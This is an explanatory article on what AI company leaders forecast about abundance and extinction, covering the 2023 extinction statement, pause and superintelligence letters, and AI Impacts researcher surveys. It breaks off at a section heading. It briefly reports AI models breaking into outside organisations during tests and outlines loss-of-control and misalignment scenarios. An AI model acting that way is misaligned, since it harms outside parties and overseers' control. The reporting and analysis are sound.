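# What AI industry leaders expect from AI, from abundance to human extinction

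## What leaders mean by transformation, abundance and extinction

Many people who run the leading AI companies expect AI to change the world about as much as industrialisation did. Several say it could bring great prosperity but could also end humanity, while others in the industry call the claim about extinction baseless. Industry leaders have made these forecasts in interviews, essays, open statements, surveys, testimony to legislators and documents for investors.

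Leaders sometimes make both forecasts in one speech. When the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". In the same remarks, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*, he listed misuse, economic disruption and loss of control among AI's hazards. Such statements are hard to compare because speakers use the same words for different things and often don't say when or under what conditions they expect something to happen.

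### The companies and the people

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as president. Seven employees left OpenAI to start Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as a company that would put more weight on safety. They included Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must legally balance shareholders' interests with the public good (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

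Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He ran the lab until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). He made most of his well-known forecasts while he was DeepMind's chief executive.

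Elon Musk is chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) discusses a possible merger of the two. His AI company, xAI, merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips most labs use to train their models. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and eleven days later Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Other recurring figures in the debate are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the extinction warning.

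### Transformation, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Executives tend to describe it through historical comparisons. Hassabis has described AI's social impact as closer to that of fire or electricity than to that of mobile phones or the internet (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). Huang has spoken of "the beginning of a new industrial revolution". These comparisons indicate how large the change would be, but not how fast it would happen. The first industrial revolution took generations, whereas Amodei said in early 2025 that by 2030 AI systems would resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people.

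Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary by speaker. Pillay reported that Altman and Musk expected AI to match people within four years at most cognitive work, which she described as any job that needs only a laptop. Because this definition covers only intellectual work, an executive could announce AGI while people still did nearly all the building, nursing and cooking.

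Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Musk has distinguished two levels. In February 2025, he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human within a few years and "smarter than all humans combined" around 2029 or 2030. Altman treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. In a post of 30 November 2026, covered in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called for limits on how smart it may become relative to people, and said the limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improve.

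The word has since also been used in a much weaker sense. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", to remove any negative connotations, and Musk adopted the term, according to Associated Press' *A SpaceX-Tesla Megamerger Could Benefit Both Companies and Elon Musk's Personal Fortune* (2026). A remark about "super intelligence" from late 2026 may therefore refer only to current chatbots and chips.

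Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Jeff Dean, Alphabet's chief scientist before Hassabis, left in 2026 to found a company that aims to achieve this. Pacing, a word Amodei and Altman both used that autumn, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

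### Abundance and economic empowerment

Abundance is the forecast that AI will make goods, services, cures and knowledge cheap and plentiful. Examples include Amodei's prediction of a compressed century of medical progress and Altman's "new renaissance". Altman used that phrase in a stage interview in December 2026, where he said people will simply be able to build ideas that would once have taken a full team and years of work (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

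Economic empowerment is the further claim that ordinary people receive the gains, as income, as ownership or through their own use of AI. It doesn't follow from abundance. Nadella has said he is "haunted" by how late the industrial revolution reached the parts of India where he grew up, and that he is looking for something that would do for everyone what it did for the West. His remark implies that a technology can enrich some countries for generations before it enriches others. Amodei's example also involves a delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

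Altman's renaissance is mostly a claim about what people could use AI to do. Someone whose employer no longer needs them may gain an extraordinary tool but lose their salary, and whether they are better off depends on prices, taxes and what they can sell. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Pillay that people conflate AI that helps workers with AI that replaces them. OpenAI also uses "human empowerment" in a broader sense, which concerns who steers the future as much as who gets paid. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and Brockman argued in an essay of 30 November that empowerment is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it.

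### Extinction, lost control and misuse

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. Musk's word "annihilation" refers to extinction. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Their concern fits the wider category, because people could lose that control and all survive. An engineered disease that killed most of the world's population would be worse than any event in recorded history, but it would fall outside both definitions if the survivors recovered.

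Doomsday scenarios generally fall into two groups, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026): a self-improving AI comes to control people, or a rogue state or other malicious actor uses AI to do the damage. The first is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, and the second is misuse, meaning that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Hackers misused Anthropic's AI in 2025 to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Worry about loss of control grew in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests, though some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

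The usual explanation for how people would lose control of AI is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI's essay argues that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. Altman has also warned that power could become concentrated in one person or company, even if AI systems follow instructions.

The risk a speaker fears most largely explains the remedy they favour. In *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) sorted fourteen authors and documents by the risk they named. He found that the American sources mostly named loss of control and proposed some check on AI development, such as a slowdown, a safety threshold or a watchdog. Zuckerberg named concentrated power and proposed spreading AI as widely as possible, partly through open models that anyone can download. LeCun held that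 the talk of doom was itself the harm. The remedies can conflict, since open models weaken a monopoly but also equip anyone who intends misuse.

### Why a bare p(doom) is ambiguous

P(doom) is industry slang for a speaker's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The number means little unless the speaker specifies which outcome it covers, over what period and under what conditions.

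If the yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant *h*, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A 10 per cent chance within ten years therefore implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year, while a 10 per cent chance by 2100, counted from the end of 2026, implies only about 0.14 per cent a year. If the higher yearly risk lasted until 2100, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 54 per cent.

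"10 per cent if superintelligence is built" is a different claim, because the listener must multiply it by the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. Superintelligence adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk if that chance is 20 per cent, and 9 points if it is 90 per cent.

The constant rate is a convenience for comparing numbers, and I doubt that many of the speakers believe in it.

Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of systems that outperform humans, with little risk before then. On that view, an estimate of the risk if such systems are built reflects how dangerous the speaker thinks they are, while an estimate of the risk by a given date also depends on how soon the speaker expects them. Two people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be can therefore give very different odds for 2035.

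Musk's best-known estimate is hard to interpret because it has no period or condition attached. Pillay reported that in February 2025 Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20 per cent. That works out to more than 4 per cent a year if he meant by 2030, but about 0.3 per cent a year if he meant by 2100.

### Kinds of statement

Statements also differ in who hears them and in what a falsehood would cost the speaker.

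| Kind | Main audience | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Public, officials, possible recruits | Reputation; critics can quote it for years |
| Interview | The host's audience | Usually little |
| Signed statement | Press and governments | Reputation, spread over many signatories |
| Survey answer | Researchers, later the press | Almost nothing if anonymous |
| Testimony | Legislators | Possible prosecution for a knowing falsehood |
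| Prospectus | Investors | Lawsuits and regulatory action over material errors or omissions |

These consequences apply mainly to statements of fact. Nobody can prosecute an executive for a mistaken forecast about 2040, and a prosecutor would need evidence of what the speaker privately believed to show that a forecast was insincere. Careful witnesses exploit this. When Huang met two House committees in December 2026, amid questions about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, he called it his "firm belief" that the company complied with export law. According to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang believes he didn't share sensitive information* (2026), the phrasing seemed to leave him wiggle room.

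Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus that lists risk factors, the dangers to the business that investors should know about. Lawyers tend to include even remote dangers, because leaving out a real one can lead to a lawsuit and including a remote one rarely does. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus therefore strongly suggests that the company thought the risk worth disclosing, but it is poor evidence of how likely the company's leaders think the catastrophe is.

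Leaders can emphasize different things to different audiences without saying anything false. Altman published an essay calling for limits on superintelligence on 30 November 2026. He gave his "new renaissance" interview alongside the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), at an AWS conference, as OpenAI and AWS announced a wider partnership. He described OpenAI's next models there as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The two positions are compatible, since he also wrote in the essay that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but someone who heard only one of them would get a one-sided picture of his views.

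Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that the idealism of leaders' public statements is often disconnected from the business logic behind their decisions. Promises are more useful than forecasts for testing this, because outsiders can compare them with what a company does. For example, Amodei said on Anthropic's first day of trading that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe.

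### Early warnings, 1951 to 2015

People feared losing control to AI long before there were AI companies to promote. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Within a decade, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel published a written interview on the web forum LessWrong with Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis the year before. Asked about human extinction as a result of badly made AI, Legg replied that the answer depended on definitions. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The range is very wide, but Legg specified an outcome, a period and a condition,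 which is more than Musk did for his 20 per cent. Legg was also writing for a small specialist readership, years before DeepMind had a famous product, so it is hard to read his answer as advertising.

Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, disagreed about values more than about the probability of disaster. Parekh writes that they reportedly argued all night at a firepit in Napa, California, in 2015. Page described a digital utopia, Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Parekh tells the story at second hand, so the exact words may be unreliable. If the account is right, though, Page objected partly to the idea that human beings should come first, and no estimate of probability could have settled that. Later that year Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, who had written a few months earlier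 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

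## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, published a 22-word statement. According to the text, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of his company's two closest rivals. Eight years earlier, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

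The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had quit Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The major labs, whose chiefs made the statement famous, did not write it. They received the text after these experts had seen it, and some of their employees signed.

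According to a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took them seriously. A belief is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet if she assumes her colleagues would think her a crank, and seeing their names on the statement removes that reason for silence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. That description can't apply to Altman, who had written in February 2023 that OpenAI would operate "as if these risks are existential", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023).

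The statement's influence depended on who signed it, so forged signatures would have discredited it. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Hendrycks kept the text short so that people who disagreed about what the danger was, or how to address it, could all sign. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also said people might object to small details in a longer text. Hendrycks told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that he hoped the sentence would get people thinking about policies.

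### What the words commit a signatory to

Mitigating a risk means reducing it, not necessarily eliminating it or stopping the activity that creates it. A lab that tests its models for dangerous abilities can therefore say it is mitigating the risk while it trains its next model.

Signing a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" commits a person to the view that the risk is above zero and large enough to matter. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can sign, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. Even the lower figure can justify making the risk a priority, because with about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to about 8 million expected deaths. The statement gives no probability, time period or condition, so nobody can derive a p(doom) from it.

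It also names no mechanism. "From AI" covers misuse as well as loss of control, and experts who signed had several routes in mind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised four that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks and a signatory, had described shortly before:

- a malicious person could instruct an AI system to do harm
- people could specify a goal badly, so that the system pursues something they didn't want
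- a system could adopt intermediate goals of its own that achieve the main one at too great a cost
- competition among AI systems could favour the more selfish ones, as evolution does among animals

These would call for different remedies. Keeping a model's files secret might stop the malicious user, but it would not fix the badly specified goal.

"Global priority" is even vaguer. The sentence makes reducing the risk a priority without specifying what should give way to it, and DW pointed out that it doesn't assign the work to anyone. Some signatories had concrete proposals. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and Altman had separately supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Signing the sentence did not commit anyone to either proposal or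 to slowing down.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war attracted most of the attention. The center's own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and CIO Dive described the signatories as equating the risks. But the sentence compares only the priority the risks deserve. It does not specify whether they are equally likely or equally large, and "alongside" could mean equal rank or just a place on the same list.

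Governments have signed treaties about nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, so anyone who signed a statement comparing AI risk to nuclear war would struggle to argue afterwards that AI needs no public oversight at all. In the press release, Hendrycks cited international cooperation on nuclear risk as the model and asked for the same level of effort. But the nuclear powers have spent decades reducing the risk of war while keeping their arsenals, so the precedent is a comfortable one for a company that intends to keep building AI. Pandemics are a stranger comparison, because most start without anyone intending to make a pathogen, whereas AI systems come from companies that could decide not to make them, an option the statement doesn't mention.

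### Who signed and who stayed out

Roose counted more than 350 signatories at launch. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generator company Stability AI, also signed. The center's list also includes Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief technology officer and chief scientist.

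The best-known signatories from the largest technology companies ranked a level below chief executive. They included Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. A parent company could also take a different tone from a lab chief who signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) sets the DeepMind signatures beside a later remark by Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

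LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, did not sign. The center noted in its press release that none of Meta's leaders had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face. Musk did not sign either, as Meyer observed, but the center's list now includes two co-founders of his company xAI.

Those who didn't sign the statement may have had different reasons. LeCun and Zuckerberg had publicly dismissed the danger, so their absence fits what they said. Musk had signed a much more demanding letter about AI two months earlier, so disbelief in the danger is unlikely to explain why he didn't sign this one.

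### Two statements that asked for action

The earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. Systems that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue.

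The letter also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models, and added, "That point is now."

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, and the total later reached 31,810. The company heads who signed included Musk, Mostaque and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller AI lab. According to Roose, few signatures came from the leading labs. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reported. Six weeks later he signed the extinction statement, which had far less nuance but, as Meyer noted, did not call for a pause.

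On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no date and does not cover weaker AI systems. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed all three texts, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

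The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports more than 800 signatories at launch. They included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cites a US poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who are unsure or want light regulation don't necessarily oppose the race.

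The heads of the leading labs did not sign the Superintelligence Statement. The online essay *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to sign, and said that Altman and Zuckerberg should too.

| Statement | What it asked of AI companies | Company heads who signed | Company heads who did not | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
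| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Musk, Mostaque, Leahy | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Over 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Suleyman, Mostaque | Musk, Zuckerberg | Over 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Don't develop superintelligence until both conditions hold | None of the frontier lab chiefs | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg | Over 800 at launch, later 134,015 |

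The men who ran the leading labs signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of their companies, but not the pause letter or the 2025 statement, which would have restricted what they could build. Musk's decisions also matched his interests. He signed the pause letter when he had no competing model, announced xAI four months later, and did not sign the 2025 statement once xAI was competing. Mostaque signed both 2023 texts, but Stability AI was best known for generating images, and the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

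Altman's response to European regulation also suggests that he found it easier to endorse a global priority than to accept a specific law. In the month of the extinction statement, he said that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if the bloc's planned AI rules went too far, then reversed himself two days later, according to CIO Dive.

Self-interest isn't the only explanation, because even people who supported the pause letter doubted its main demand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed it, told a Senate subcommittee that he had taken it "spiritually not literally" and wasn't sure that work on systems beyond GPT-4 needed to stop. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, had a deeper objection to the superintelligence statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball thought any workable version of the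 policy "would not feel nice to sign". A worldwide prohibition would need a global authority to enforce it, and Ball feared what that authority might do. He also couldn't see how existing research could proceed in practice under a prohibition that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe.

Tegmark answered that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". The analogy supports stating a goal first and drafting the law later. It is a weaker answer to Ball's worry about power, since each country could ban child labour without waiting for the rest of the world.

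A lab chief might sincerely want a worldwide halt and still think it impossible to arrange. The essay that urged lab chiefs to sign calls this "an awfully convenient belief", and the criticism has some merit. The usual reason for not stopping alone is that a less careful rival would take the lead. A rule binding every company would remove that reason, and signing a call for such a rule doesn't oblige anyone to stop first. A lab chief would still have a commercial reason to refuse, because much of a frontier lab's value to investors depends on what it may build next.

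The May 2023 signatures are therefore limited evidence of belief. They separate people who thought the danger deserved serious attention from those who thought it baseless, which was worth knowing in 2023. But they show almost nothing about how likely the signatories thought extinction was, because people with very low and very high estimates would both have signed. The signatures would have been better evidence if signatories had to give something up. The lab chiefs have since moved a little in that direction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had each called for regulation in writing. Later that month Amodei signed an employees' letter that, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

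### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Critics of the extinction statement repeated a complaint they had already made about the pause letter, that talk of a hypothetical apocalypse takes limited attention away from problems such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype", told Popular Science in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that the talk of extinction distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms, such as exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. The institute wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions. In June an editorial in the journal *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang,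 low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He argued that societies can manage several risks at once, and the press release listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate ones. Meyer asked Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who signed the statement, whether he might be drawing attention away from global warming. McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

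In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 different participants to test whether people's concern works like a fixed budget. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be if they occurred.

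The existential headlines worked as one would expect on existential fears. They raised the perceived capability of AI to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If concern were a fixed budget, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
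|---|---|---|
| Capability (five-point scale) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36, not significant after correction (second study) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (ten-point scale) | −0.42, borderline after correction (second study) | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one result supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact. Its corrected *p*-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the fall didn't reappear in the larger third study. In that study participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

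This study is decent evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention over time, since participants read five headlines rather than months of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, while ministers and foundations with limited time and money have to choose which to prioritize.

That institutional version of the objection is closer to what Baker and *Nature* had in mind, and the experiments don't test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,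 who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The extinction question did reach people who set agendas. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully", and in November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. To show that attention to extinction displaced attention to present harms, someone would have to compare what governments spent and legislated on each before and after the statement.

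## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers provide estimates of the probability of extinction, which the extinction statement did not give. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The anonymous answers help show whether the executives' hopes and fears are unusual among people who know the technology, though the respondents are not company heads and many work at universities.

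### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The team found about 20,000 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation was vague about the topic, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. Respondents received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of those with a working address, 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, answered. The two earlier waves had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

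Many of the questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 10 per cent chance that such machines would be feasible by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

### Five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad

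Grace and her colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The question's example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction.

Respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 9 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent of them gave it at least 10 per cent, and one in ten gave it at least 25 per cent.

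Of all respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while 59 per cent of the net pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

Many researchers who answered anonymously forecast both abundance and possible extinction, as Altman and Amodei do. Commercial motives therefore aren't needed to explain why someone would believe both, even if the combination can sound like a contradiction or a sales technique when it comes from an industry leader.

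### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the most general question was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16 per cent.

For example, suppose five researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent, and the mean is 16 per cent (80 divided by five). If the most worried researcher raised her estimate from 64 to 94 per cent, the mean would rise to 22 per cent but the median would stay at 5 per cent.

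Headlines reporting that researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or at 16 per cent can both be accurate. The lower number is closer to what a typical researcher thinks, while the higher one also reflects a minority with very high estimates.

### How the wording changed the answers

AI Impacts assigned the three extinction questions at random, so differences between the answers should mostly come from the wording. The table also includes the question with five outcomes.

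| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, as one of five, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

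In the first two rows, people gave higher numbers for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, but each person saw only one version of the question. People often rate a specific story as more likely than the general category it belongs to, probably because the story is easier to imagine, and that may have happened here.

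The mean in the last row, by contrast, is surprisingly low. The question assumes that very capable machines arrive, and "extremely bad" can cover disasters other than extinction. Both should raise the estimate, but the mean was the lowest of the four. Perhaps respondents gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes.

These differences mean that 5 per cent is not a precise measurement. Under every wording, though, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

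### What moved by December 2024

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio described the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

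| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could do all occupations by | 2116 | 2098 |
| Would feel most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 38% | 34% |
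| Would feel most optimistic if it were slower | 35% | 34% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few per cent of respondents change their minds. Responses in 2023 were already close to the point where the median would jump. In 2024, with the three wordings pooled, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Musk's 20 per cent is well above the typical researcher's estimate but far from the most extreme, although the researchers' question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

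Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the time researchers expected to wait for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18.

Equal shares of researchers in 2024 favoured faster and slower AI progress, though the share that wanted it *much* slower grew from 5 to 9 per cent.

All of this predates the AI break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Newer polls suggest more support for slowing down, but they are weak evidence. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or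 stopping frontier development. The two articles may well describe the same poll, if the second figure also includes researchers who want to stop development altogether. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. A question about frontier systems also differs from AI Impacts' question about the pace of AI progress worldwide.

### What worries researchers most

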